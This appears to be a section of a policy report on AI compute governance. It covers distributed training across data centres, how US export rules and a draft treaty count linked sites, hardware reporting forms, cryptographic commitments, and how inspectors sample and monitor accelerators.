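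Distance also adds delay. Light takes about 5.5 milliseconds to travel 1,100 kilometres through fibre, and NVIDIA says the delay between distant regions is often 20 milliseconds or more. This hardly matters for one exchange every ten seconds, but it would greatly slow tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations between chips and needs several exchanges for every layer of the model. With 100 layers and four exchanges in each, a 20-millisecond delay would add eight seconds to every pass through the model. Engineers therefore keep that traffic inside a site. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, Google did this with its first Gemini model by putting a copy of the model on each group of 4,096 TPUs and using data parallelism between groups, some of which were in different data centres.

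### Training with fewer exchanges

Sites can train a model together without exchanging gradients at every step. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had each group of accelerators train its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps. The groups then combined their parameter changes into one update to the shared model and started again from the result. With eight groups, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed about 500 times less communication. The models were small, with at most 400 million parameters.

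For the trillion-parameter model, exchanging 2 terabytes every 500 steps cuts average traffic from 1.6 terabits to 3.2 gigabits per second. Each exchange is still the same size, so a slow link causes equally long waits, but less often. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, shortens the wait by sending the update in parts while training continues and using fewer bits for each number.

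Several groups have since trained much larger models this way. In late 2024 Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines spread over three continents, and reported that the machines spent 83–96% of their time computing. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained over the internet in 2026 on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Its developers described this as the largest run of its kind to date. By the six-operations rule, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the training limit in the draft treaty and one-eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

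Efficiency depends on more than the time spent computing. Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and combining them can lose some of what each has learned. The loss tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges, and developers may need more computing power to make up for it. Nobody has published a frontier-scale run that measures this loss, so the high percentages in the last column of the table are an upper limit on efficiency.

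Home connections remain too slow for training the largest models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model with ordinary data parallelism over typical home upload speeds of 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years. Exchanging updates 500 times less often would reduce this to ten years. Also using a 10-gigabit connection, which is 167 times faster and which many businesses can buy, would reduce the communication time to about three weeks. A company with a few ordinary data centres therefore has a far better chance of evading a rule than thousands of volunteers.

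Some training needs no exchange of gradients between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. One site can generate the attempts and send them as text to a second site, which updates the model and occasionally returns a new copy. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The site that generates attempts may do most of the computing, but an inspector who looked only for gradient traffic would conclude that it had no part in the training.

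### Distance and link speed as legal tests

The 2023 US order counted each data centre separately, so an owner with 40,000 H100s at each of two sites would have stayed below the order's threshold of about 50,500 H100s, however fast the link between the sites. If linking the sites reduced their combined speed by 4%, as in Nvidia's test, they would have done the work of 76,800 H100s in one place.

The 2024 BIS proposal allowed a cluster to span several sites, but an owner could have stayed exempt by keeping the link between them at 300 gigabits per second or less. For the trillion-parameter model, a 100-gigabit link with an exchange every 500 steps leaves the accelerators idle only 3% of the time. The owner could therefore have avoided reporting with little lost computing time, but would have had to accept any loss in model quality.

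Both tests still identify most of the clusters that companies build openly, because developers gain a lot from short cables and fast links and pay heavily for them. But if the tests are used as limits, they have the same weakness as the 2022 chip rule, because an owner can legally stay below them by giving up some efficiency.

Epoch AI groups buildings for a different purpose, which is to count data centres from outside. It counts buildings as one data centre if they are generally less than 10 kilometres apart and have the same hardware owner or facility operator, even if they don't share a network. By this rule, one operator's unconnected buildings on a campus are a single data centre, while WhiteFibre's two sites are separate even though customers use them as one cluster. The rule is convenient for outsiders, who can measure distance but usually can't tell which buildings a cable connects.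 A regulator that can ask for network records has less reason to use it.

### What BIS means by "linked data centers"

The November 2026 BIS rule treats sites as "linked data centers" if networking infrastructure connects them to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", as quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The definition does not depend on distance or link speed. The rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, applies to what restricted companies receive from one foreign data centre or from a linked group. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by computing remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026).

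According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". An ordinary internet connection may therefore be enough to link two sites, and an operator cannot avoid the rule simply by fitting a slower cable. But the definition could also cover cloud companies that have never trained a model across sites, because they routinely copy data and shift work between data centres so that a fault at one does not interrupt service.

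Lawyers disagree about what the definition requires. WilmerHale describes linked data centres as sites that share resources *and* workloads, while another summary in the National Law Review says resources *or* workloads. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) refers to networks that *enable* sites to operate together. A link that the operator has installed but never used for shared work might count on that reading, but probably not on WilmerHale's. Two sites that exchange model updates every few hours are clearly sharing work, but it is uncertain whether they also "replicate data" in the sense BIS intends.

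Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. The firm expects the definition to be technically hard to apply and advises companies to document their method. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the way sites are combined a key issue for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. It suggests that operators with several sites consider serving restricted customers from separate equipment. That might make the totals easier to calculate, but it would not reduce them if the equipment were still part of the same linked group.

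The definition doesn't cover Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, because the rule applies to data centres outside the United States. A US regulator that wanted to count the two sites as one cluster would need a separate rule.

### Four ways of adding up three sites

Suppose two cloud companies, Alder and Birch, run three data centres outside the United States. An AI developer uses chips at all three for one training run, and the sites exchange data every few hundred steps. A Chinese company rents the remaining chips.

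| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Alder | Birch | Alder |
| H100s installed | 600 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Connection | Dedicated link to B | Dedicated link to A | Internet only |
| H100s used by the developer | 300 | 200 | 700 |
| H100s rented by the Chinese company | 300 | 300 | 300 |

A site-by-site list would give 1,000 H100s as the largest cluster. Each way of combining the sites gives a different total.

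| Add together | What it includes | Total H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with one owner | All of A and C | 1,600 |
| Sites with a dedicated link | All of A and B | 1,100 |
| Chips working on one job | The developer's share of all three | 1,200 |
| Chips serving one customer | The Chinese company's share of all three | 900 |

The BIS rule combines the customer and link tests. If only A and B are linked, the Chinese company has access to 600 H100s, which is below the limit of about 760. If the internet connection makes C a linked site too, the company has access to 900, and the suppliers need a licence. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 450 of the 900 chips, neither exceeds the limit alone, so whether the suppliers need a licence depends on whether BIS adds the two companies' chips together.

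Counting more sites as one cluster does not always make a rule stricter. According to WilmerHale, under an older control BIS also asks whether a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the centre's computing power. The Chinese company uses 60% of the computing power at site B and 55% at A and B together, but only 43% across all three sites. If the older control allowed operators to combine sites, they could define a data centre broadly to bring a customer's share below half.

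Grouping by owner is the easiest rule to apply, because an agency can work from purchase records and company registers. It also suits a treaty, since an owner could switch all its chips to one job within days. But it misses the cooperation between Alder and Birch. Grouping by link includes that cooperation but leaves out site C, which has more of the developer's chips than the other two sites combined.

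Grouping data centres by training job most closely reflects what someone is training, but usually only the developer and the cloud companies can see the job, and only once the run has begun. Grouping by customer fits export rules but is hard to apply when a customer rents from unconnected suppliers. If a company rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated cloud companies, it would have 2,100, but each cloud company would see only its own 700.

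An inventory can use the individual site as its basic entry and record owners, links and users separately, so that the agency can calculate every total in the table. For a reporting threshold, the safer rule is to add up all accelerators that one organisation owns or rents, wherever they are and however slow the connections between them. Developers who pool chips from several owners could still avoid reporting under that rule unless whoever organises the training run also had to report its total size.

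## Requiring owners and operators to report what they hold

An agency can record owners, links and users separately only if someone supplies that information. Companies rarely publish it, so the agency needs a law that requires them to report it. The United States came close to imposing such a requirement in 2024, but its current rules mostly concern hardware that goes abroad.

### The US reporting plan of 2023 and 2024

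Executive Order 14110 applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. BIS began with a narrower group. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing powerful models or planning to, according to the Federal Register. A cloud company that only rented out chips might not have received the survey.

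BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that US industry can supply the country's defence. The Act also allows the president to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so the government could have checked the answers.

In September 2024 BIS proposed regular reports. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives this timetable:

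| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of any reportable cluster or training run, including those planned for the next six months | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answer the questions BIS sends back | 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete filing | 14 days |
| Clarify an answer | 7 days |
| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Every quarter for the next seven quarters |

The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities could count as companies. The proposal apparently did not cover subsidiaries formed under another country's law, so a US cloud company might have avoided reporting a foreign cluster by holding it through such a subsidiary.

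BIS had to ask about training activities and their security, who held the finished model's parameters, the results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security, but not about the hardware itself. The order required owners to report each cluster's location and total computing power, and BIS could add questions, but the proposal did not require it to ask for chip models, quantities, network layouts or tenants. Even if BIS had adopted the proposal unchanged, it might not have received enough information for an inventory.

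BIS does not appear to have finalised the proposal, and the order's revocation in January 2025 removed the instruction to collect the data. A later president could still use the powers in the Defense Production Act again, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### What US export rules require now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now collects hardware data mainly through export licences. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. To avoid a presumption of refusal, an applicant must state how many units of the model it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. The computing power it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to those customers.

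This requirement gives BIS a figure for how many chips of a given model US customers have received, which it otherwise lacks. But it covers only models that someone wants to sell to China, and it does not show where in the United States the chips are.

The applicant must also list the chip's TPP, memory capacity and bandwidth, link speed and peak power. An independent US laboratory then tests a sample that it chooses from every shipment. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the sale. An agency can therefore trust these specifications more than those in a data sheet.

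The November 2026 rule is much broader. In addition to the limit of 12,000,000 TPP on remote computing for Chinese and other restricted companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chip factories face stricter checks on who designed the chips they make. Together the two rules create these duties:

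| Duty | Who has it | What BIS receives or can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application for H200-class chips to China or Macau | Exporter | US shipments, chip specifications, site security, list of remote users from eight countries or territories |
| Licence for a foreign data centre above the remote-computing limit | Exporter, or whoever holds the hardware later | Application, reviewed case by case |
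| Customer checks | Exporter, using the data centre's own checks | Records showing whether restricted persons own or control any customers |
| Monthly report on exempt sales in the five countries | Supplier to US-headquartered companies | Parties and their parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity, date |
| Report on an exempt recommender system | Whoever relies on the exemption | Online report |

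The exemption in the last row covers computing used only to rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media companies do.

The licence duty continues after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that a data centre may need a licence because its customers have changed, even if no chip has moved and the operator had no part in importing the chips. Operators therefore need a running total of the computing power they provide to restricted companies. Those that already provided a "significant volume" before the rule must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule does not define "significant".

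The customer checks reach further down the supply chain than an ordinary sales record, and can cover a customer in an unrestricted country that is training a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter first resolves the doubt. This gives exporters a strong reason to insist on answers, and an inventory law could use the same presumption.

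Even full compliance would not give BIS a national inventory. The remote-access control applies only to foreign data centres, and the monthly reports record sales, not the chips a company already has. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include the product name and stock code, but need not include serial numbers or network equipment.

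The rule could also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the power to impose every part of the rule without it. If a court struck down part of the rule, an inventory that depends on it could lose some of its data.

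### European and state laws

The European Union collects data about data centres and AI models, but not about accelerators. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their location, owner, operator, power and energy use each year, but not how many accelerators they have. A rack of 72 B200s needs roughly 130 kilowatts, so a site with four such racks would have to report. The European Commission publishes only totals, but an EU agency could use the individual reports to identify which sites to contact.

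The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources and time they used for training, though developers of most open-source models are exempt. If a company reported 4 × 10^25 operations over 90 days, it would have averaged 5.1 × 10^18 operations per second. That would take about 6,500 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, or about 13,000 at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. This estimate covers only the chips used to train that model, and the company could own or rent many more.

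In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate frontier developers. They mainly cover safety plans and incidents, and none of them appears to require a hardware list. Whether California's law covers a developer depends on the computing power used to train its model, so covered companies need to know that total. But they do not have to tell the state which chips they used or where.

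### Why owner, operator and user need separate entries

The developers that use the most computing power often own little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | Central estimate, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Main source of hardware |
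|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 30% of the computing power of all AI chips sold by then. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million of that between them, but a register of owners would have listed almost none under their names. It would have listed most of their share under Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

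A register of owners would also overstate what Google DeepMind uses. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and DeepMind's share was between a fifth and a half. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between its own AI developers, its cloud customers and its other products. Google could resolve this by naming the main internal user of each cluster.

Some companies both supply computing power and rent it from others. SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Google rents chips to Anthropic. If an agency added up what each company said it "had", it would count many of these chips two or three times.

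According to Mondaq, the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule allowed for different companies to own the data centre, guard the building, own the chips, manage their digital security and use the computing power. For most purposes, an agency needs to know only who owns, operates and uses the chips, and who owns the building in case it has to arrange a visit.

Public documents are a poor source for the user entry. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined 3,876 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They searched each model's description, research paper and code for signs of the chips used, such as the name of Nvidia's programming software. More than 40% of the models had no such signs. Even when there is a sign, it may show only that the code runs on Nvidia chips, not that the developer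 trained the model on them.

Disclosure may be worse for closed models. Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38% of the notable closed models it lists, and Ríos and colleagues note that developers themselves disclosed it for even fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used chips from several designers, but neither says which chips trained which model. These figures cover only the type of chip, and developers have even less reason to publish how many chips they use or where they are.

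### A model declaration

The example below is for Ketterby, a fictional data centre outside the United States. Hazel Cloud runs the site and files the form every quarter.

| Site | Entry for 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location | Ketterby, with street address and coordinates |
| Building's owner | Rowan Property |
| Operator | Hazel Cloud |
| IT power | 20 megawatts available, 17.1 at the quarter's peak |
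| Links to other sites | 4 terabits per second to Hazel Cloud's site at Thornby |
| Changes in tenants | Kestrel Retail, which has a Chinese parent, went from 640 to 800 H100s |
| Plans for the next six months | Add 40 racks of B200s |

| Accelerators | B200 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Larch Leasing | Hazel Cloud |
| Held on 30 September | 5,760 | 4,400 |
| Received | 1,440 | 0 |
| Sold | 0 | 320 |
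| Scrapped | 0 | 80 |
| Held on 31 December | 7,200 | 4,000 |
| In service | 7,056 | 3,920 |
| In storage | 144 | 0 |
| Faulty | 0 | 80 |
| Scale-up system | Racks of 72 | Servers of 8 |
| Bandwidth per accelerator, one direction | 400 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| Oversubscription | None | None |
| 64-port switches | 560 | 310 |
| Users | Merlin Labs 5,040, Hazel Cloud 2,016 | Kestrel Retail 800, other customers 3,120 |

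Hazel Cloud attaches the serial numbers of the accelerators and switches, the buyer's name for the 320 chips it sold, and the recycler's receipt for the 80 it scrapped. The agency converts the entries to H100e itself and gets about 20,400 for the site.

The section on tenants shows that Kestrel Retail now has 800 H100s, up from 640. This raises its total from about 10.1 million TPP, below the limit in the November rule, to about 12.7 million, above it. Hazel Cloud would therefore need a US licence unless Kestrel uses the chips only to recommend products and the required report is on file. A form that listed only owners and chips would not have shown the change, because Hazel Cloud still owns the H100s.

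The planned racks are another reason to call Hazel Cloud. At 130 kilowatts each, the 40 racks would need 5.2 megawatts, but Ketterby has only 2.9 megawatts to spare. Hazel Cloud may be planning to remove its H100s to free up power, or it may have left a power upgrade off the form.

### Checks that catch errors

The simplest checks are on totals, and a computer can do them when the form arrives. The stock equation should balance, the chips in service, in storage and faulty should add up to the closing count, and the users' shares should add up to the chips in service. Ketterby passes all three checks.

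**Unit errors.** Suppose Hazel Cloud had counted superchips instead of GPUs. It would have declared 3,528 B200s in service, enough for only 49 racks. With 10 kilowatts for each eight-GPU server, the agency would expect the site to need about:

(49 × 130 kW) + (490 × 10 kW) = 11.3 MW

The declared peak of 17.1 megawatts would reveal the mistake, because the expected figure for the correct 98 racks is 17.6 megawatts. A reading far below the expected figure may only mean that many chips were idle, but a reading far above it means that something is missing from the form.

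The switch counts are a rougher check. The three-tier rule gives about 551 switches for the B200s and 306 for the H100s, close to the declared numbers. If Hazel Cloud had counted only 3,528 B200s, the rule would have given 276 switches for them, about half the declared number.

Larch Leasing, as the owner, may file its own return for the same 7,200 B200s. An agency that added the two returns would count the chips twice and get 14,400. It can avoid this by calculating national totals from operators' returns alone and using owners' returns only for comparison. With serial numbers, the agency can match the returns chip by chip and find any chips reported at two sites. The 320 H100s that Hazel Cloud sold should appear in the buyer's next return, and if they don't, the agency can ask the buyer about them.

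A company might file a stale report by copying last quarter's form and changing the date. Large sites have regular failures and repairs, so a list of several thousand serial numbers that stays identical for three quarters is suspicious. Comparing the form with suppliers' reports is a better test. If a supplier reported sending 21 racks to Ketterby during the quarter and Hazel Cloud declared only 20 arrivals, the other rack might still be in transit or might be in the wrong country.

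Filing often matters as much as filing carefully. On Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, or 46% a quarter if growth was steady. For a company growing that fast, a year-old entry would show 22% of current capacity and a three-month-old entry 69%. Quarterly filing seems a sensible minimum for the largest users, with an extra report within days of any very large delivery. Small owners could file once a year.

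These checks, like the stock equation, miss chips that a company leaves out of every section, so the agency also needs suppliers' records or site visits.

### Who should hold the data

| Holder | Power to demand answers | View across borders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | Strong within its own country | Mostly exports | Other countries have to take its word |
| International body | Depends on member states | All members | Members may withhold data or distrust each other's staff |
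| Independent registry | None without a law or contract | Any company that takes part | Cannot investigate |

A national agency is the obvious body to start with, because it can fine companies that don't respond. But a new government can cancel its predecessor's reporting rules, as happened with the 2023 order. A national agency also has a conflict of interest under a treaty, since its own government may be the one hiding chips.

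The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues divides the work between national authorities, which would check the declarations, and an international technical body, which would oversee verification. This makes sense because national officials know the local companies and can compel them to answer. But the threshold of 16 H100s could leave the international body responsible for tens of thousands of small entries when its staff should be concentrating on the large ones.

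A non-profit or the industry could run an independent registry. Epoch AI already does part of this job without legal powers, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows anyone to download and reuse its estimates. Outsiders can find mistakes in open data, which they couldn't do with a secret government list. However, Epoch AI depends on what companies publish, and a voluntary registry would miss the owners who have something to hide.

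The best arrangement would probably divide the work among three bodies. A national agency would collect the full declarations. A registry would match serial numbers across countries, a routine task that doesn't require tenants' names. The international body would hold national totals and a sealed copy of every declaration, so that no government could change its records unnoticed once a dispute began.

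### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep their declarations private. A competitor could use Ketterby's form to learn how much computing power Merlin Labs rents, and perhaps when its next model is due. A saboteur would be more interested in the address and network layout. The 2024 proposal treated everything companies submitted as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but that would not stop hackers from stealing it.

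Outsiders can already find the largest sites from satellite images and building permits, so keeping their reported addresses secret achieves little. Tenants' names, serial numbers and wiring deserve more protection because they are much harder to discover.

Tiered access gives each group only the data it needs. The public could see yearly national totals. Treaty partners could see totals by chip model, and the agency's export officers could see tenants and their parent companies. Only inspectors preparing a visit would need Ketterby's rack positions and network layout. The agency should keep the tiers on separate systems, because otherwise one stolen password could expose everything.

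The November rule handles reporting badly because it makes chip sellers collect information about their customers' customers. A company like Nvidia could learn who rents from every foreign cloud company it supplies. BIS could instead let data centres file the details directly with BIS and give the seller a receipt confirming that the file is complete.

Aggregation hides each company's holdings in a total, but it fails when there are few companies. If a country has two operators, each can subtract its own chips from the national total to find the other's. Statistical offices commonly withhold a total when too few companies contribute to it or when one company dominates. This rule would often apply to an AI inventory, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

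**Cryptographic commitments** are sealed entries that an owner can open later but cannot change. The owner combines an entry with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code:

code = hash(entry, random number)

The owner hands over the code and keeps the entry and the random number. Later, the owner reveals both, and the inspector repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the entry is the original one. Without the random number, someone who knew that the entry was a chip count below one million could find it in seconds by trying every possibility.

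An owner can also seal a long list and open only part of it. The owner makes a code for each serial number, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. To prove that a particular chip is among Ketterby's 11,200, Hazel Cloud would show the inspector that chip's entry and about 14 intermediate codes, which would reveal nothing about the other chips.

With a different kind of seal, a country can prove its total without revealing any site. For a site with *n* chips and a random number *r*, the sealed value is:

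C = g^n × h^r

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime. Multiplying the sealed values of two sites adds their exponents:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(n₁ + n₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

The country reveals only the two sums, and a treaty partner can check them against the sealed values. Each site must also prove that its number is not negative, because otherwise someone could seal "minus 5,000 chips" and reduce the national total. Cryptographers have standard methods for such proofs.

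Sealing an entry commits the owner to one version of the facts before inspectors choose which racks to look at. This makes lying riskier, but a sealed entry can still be false.

The amount of work depends mainly on how many owners have to file. Hazel Cloud's software can already read most of the serial numbers, so the form should take days of work rather than months once the system is running. Official estimates may be too low, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January rule to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. Gathering evidence on US supply and a foreign data centre's list of remote users will surely take longer.

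Commitments take little computation, but owners must keep the random number used to make each one, because without it they can never open the entry. The law should penalise losing a number as heavily as refusing an inspection. Otherwise owners would have a reason to lose the numbers for entries that would embarrass them.

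## Inspecting sites and sampling hardware

The figures in a declaration can add up and still be false, so an agency has to inspect the hardware in person. Opening every server at a site with 100,000 accelerators would take a small team years. Inspectors can check a random sample instead, and a few hundred chips are enough to reveal a large shortfall. Finding hardware that the owner never listed requires a different kind of search.

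### The order of an inspection

The order of the steps matters because an owner who learns too early which chips the inspectors want to see can swap them for others.

1. **Establish a baseline.** The owner files a dated list of every accelerator, with its serial number and rack position, and a floor plan. The agency keeps a sealed copy so that the owner cannot change the list later.
2. **Freeze movements.** Once the inspectors name the site, nobody may move chips into, out of or around it. The freeze should cover all the owner's sites. Otherwise a lorry could carry the same 1,000 chips from one inspected building to the next.
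3. **Count the racks.** Inspectors walk through every room with the floor plan, counting racks and servers and noting empty positions.
4. **Sample serial numbers.** Inspectors draw numbers at random from the list and find each chip. Software can report every serial number within minutes, but the operator controls that software. Inspectors should therefore read at least some numbers off the hardware, which means shutting down a server and sliding it out.
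5. **Compare the network and power equipment with the declaration.** At Ketterby, the fictional data centre with 11,200 accelerators, inspectors would look for 870 switches and for power circuits that match the declared racks.
6. **Resolve mismatches.** The owner gets a fixed time, perhaps two days, to explain each missing chip with evidence such as a repairer's receipt. If the owner cannot explain one, the inspectors draw a larger sample.
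7. **Monitor arrivals and removals.** The agency records every chip that enters or leaves from then on, so the next visit starts from a known count.

Inspectors should reveal the sampled numbers a few at a time. If they handed over the whole list in the morning, the owner's staff would have all day to prepare the last racks.

### How many serial numbers to check

If a share *p* of the declared chips is absent, the probability that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is:

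probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% probability, the sample has to be:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

If 1% of 100,000 declared accelerators are absent, a sample of 299 is enough. At 0.1%, the inspectors need about 3,000. The size of the site hardly matters, and a site with 10,000 chips and 1% of them absent would still need a sample of nearly 300. (The formula slightly overstates the sample when it is a large part of the site, so the last two rows below use an exact calculation.)

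Suppose a team needs 20 minutes to find a chip, open its server and read the number, and five teams work eight hours a day.

| Absent chips out of 100,000 | Sample for 95% probability | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 2.5 |
| 760 | 393 | 3.3 |
| 100 | About 3,000 | 25 |
| 16 | About 17,000 | 142 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 792 |

The limit in the November 2026 BIS rule equals 760 H100s, and inspectors could detect a loss of that size within a week. The draft treaty would start monitoring at 16 H100s. Sampling cannot enforce a limit that low at a large site, because most inspections would not detect the loss of 16 chips from a hall of 100,000.

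A clean sample of 299 does not rule out smaller losses. If 200 chips were absent, the sample would include at least one of them only 45% of the time. If clerks had instead mistyped 200 serial numbers, inspectors would find at least one false mismatch on nearly half of their visits, so a single mismatch does not prove cheating.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always notice when an item they check is missing. If the owner fills the gaps with dummy boards that fool inspectors half the time, the inspectors need about 600 checks for the same chance of finding a 1% loss.

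Inspectors are more likely to detect emptied racks if they check individual chips chosen at random across the site than if they check whole racks, though checking whole racks may save time. At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 accelerators fill about 1,389 racks. Suppose the owner has sold the contents of 14 racks, about 1,000 chips, and left the empty cases in place. Inspectors who check all 288 chips in four randomly chosen racks have only a 4% chance of choosing one of the 14. If they spread a similar number of checks across the whole site, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing.

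### Searching for chips that nobody listed

Suppose Hazel Cloud, Ketterby's operator, left ten of the site's B200 racks off the list. Inspectors who draw serial numbers from the list will find every chip in its place. Even if they checked all 11,200 listed chips, they would learn nothing about the 720 unlisted ones.

Inspectors therefore also have to work in the opposite direction, from the floor to the list. They choose positions in the building, read the serial numbers of whatever is there and look them up on the list. Financial auditors check warehouses in both directions for the same reason.

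Ten extra racks would show up in the rack count. Hazel Cloud could make the 720 chips harder to spot by putting them into 90 ordinary-looking servers and declaring those as storage. If the building has 3,000 servers of all kinds, inspectors would have to open about 100 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 90. That is a modest amount of work, but they have to sample from every room where a server could fit and include machines that supposedly contain no accelerators. An owner who can keep one room locked can defeat the search by hiding the servers there.

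Inspectors can find such a room by tracing cables and power circuits. Ten racks of B200s need about 1.3 megawatts, which requires heavy cables. The owner could switch the racks off during the visit, so inspectors should compare the declaration with months of readings from a meter that the owner cannot alter.

A floor search ends at the site's fence. Hardware in an undeclared building elsewhere is a job for satellites and other outside evidence.

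### Keeping watch between visits

An inspection result can be out of date as soon as the freeze on moving hardware ends. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose registering and counting chips, then checking a random sample in person. If visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being moved, they would add cameras and portal monitoring (watching every exit hardware could pass through). They cite the 1991 START treaty, under which US inspectors watched the gates of a Russian missile factory.

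Checking the accelerators that enter and leave a data centre would be manageable. If 3% of 100,000 accelerators fail each year, an average of about eight a day leave for repair or disposal, and a similar number of replacements arrive. A full rack needs a loading dock, but a single accelerator board fits in a rucksack, so guards would have to search people as well as lorries.

Scher and Thiergart would most likely have inspectors install their own cameras inside the data centre and point them at the chips, to show that nobody removes, swaps or rewires them. Tamper-evident seals could further reduce the inspectors' work, since they have less reason to open a server if last year's seal is intact.

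Power and traffic measurements can also show what the declared chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that an operator could add to existing hardware:

- **Network taps** copy the data passing between chips, so that a secure system can compare it with the work the operator declared.
- **Analog sensors** record physical quantities such as power use. Inspectors estimate from them how much computing the site did in total, and repeat samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster to see whether the declared jobs explain that total.

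Operators can easily disguise training if inspectors rely on power readings alone. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that makes training about 20% slower so that its power use looks like that of running a finished model. They think the readings would be more reliable if inspectors could first see the code and record the power pattern of an approved job, then compare later readings with that pattern.

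They find limits on traffic more promising. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer text queries, but exchanging training updates between groups would be too slow to be practical. Inspectors could check this with physical access and cameras, without seeing any code. But the limits could block legitimate work such as processing video, and new training methods that need less communication might get around them.

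In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the harsher assumptions that training across many small data centres will work almost as well as training in one, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use some of the chips to be inspected. They still expect states to be able to verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. One scheme would need special verification hardware in each data centre, as well as a jointly checked data centre that can analyse secret information without revealing it.

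| Method | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking identifiers | Inspectors enter the halls and open servers | Under a year, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Portal monitoring | Joint control of every exit | Under two years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Cameras | Inspectors' own cameras near the chips | Cameras are standard, but foreign access to them is not |
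| Power sensors | Sensors on site, samples of declared work, a trusted cluster | Baker and colleagues say research is still needed |
| Network taps | Devices on the links between chips | Baker and colleagues say research is still needed |
| Full verification of rules on computing | Verification hardware on site and a jointly checked data centre | Harack and colleagues say five years of serious effort |

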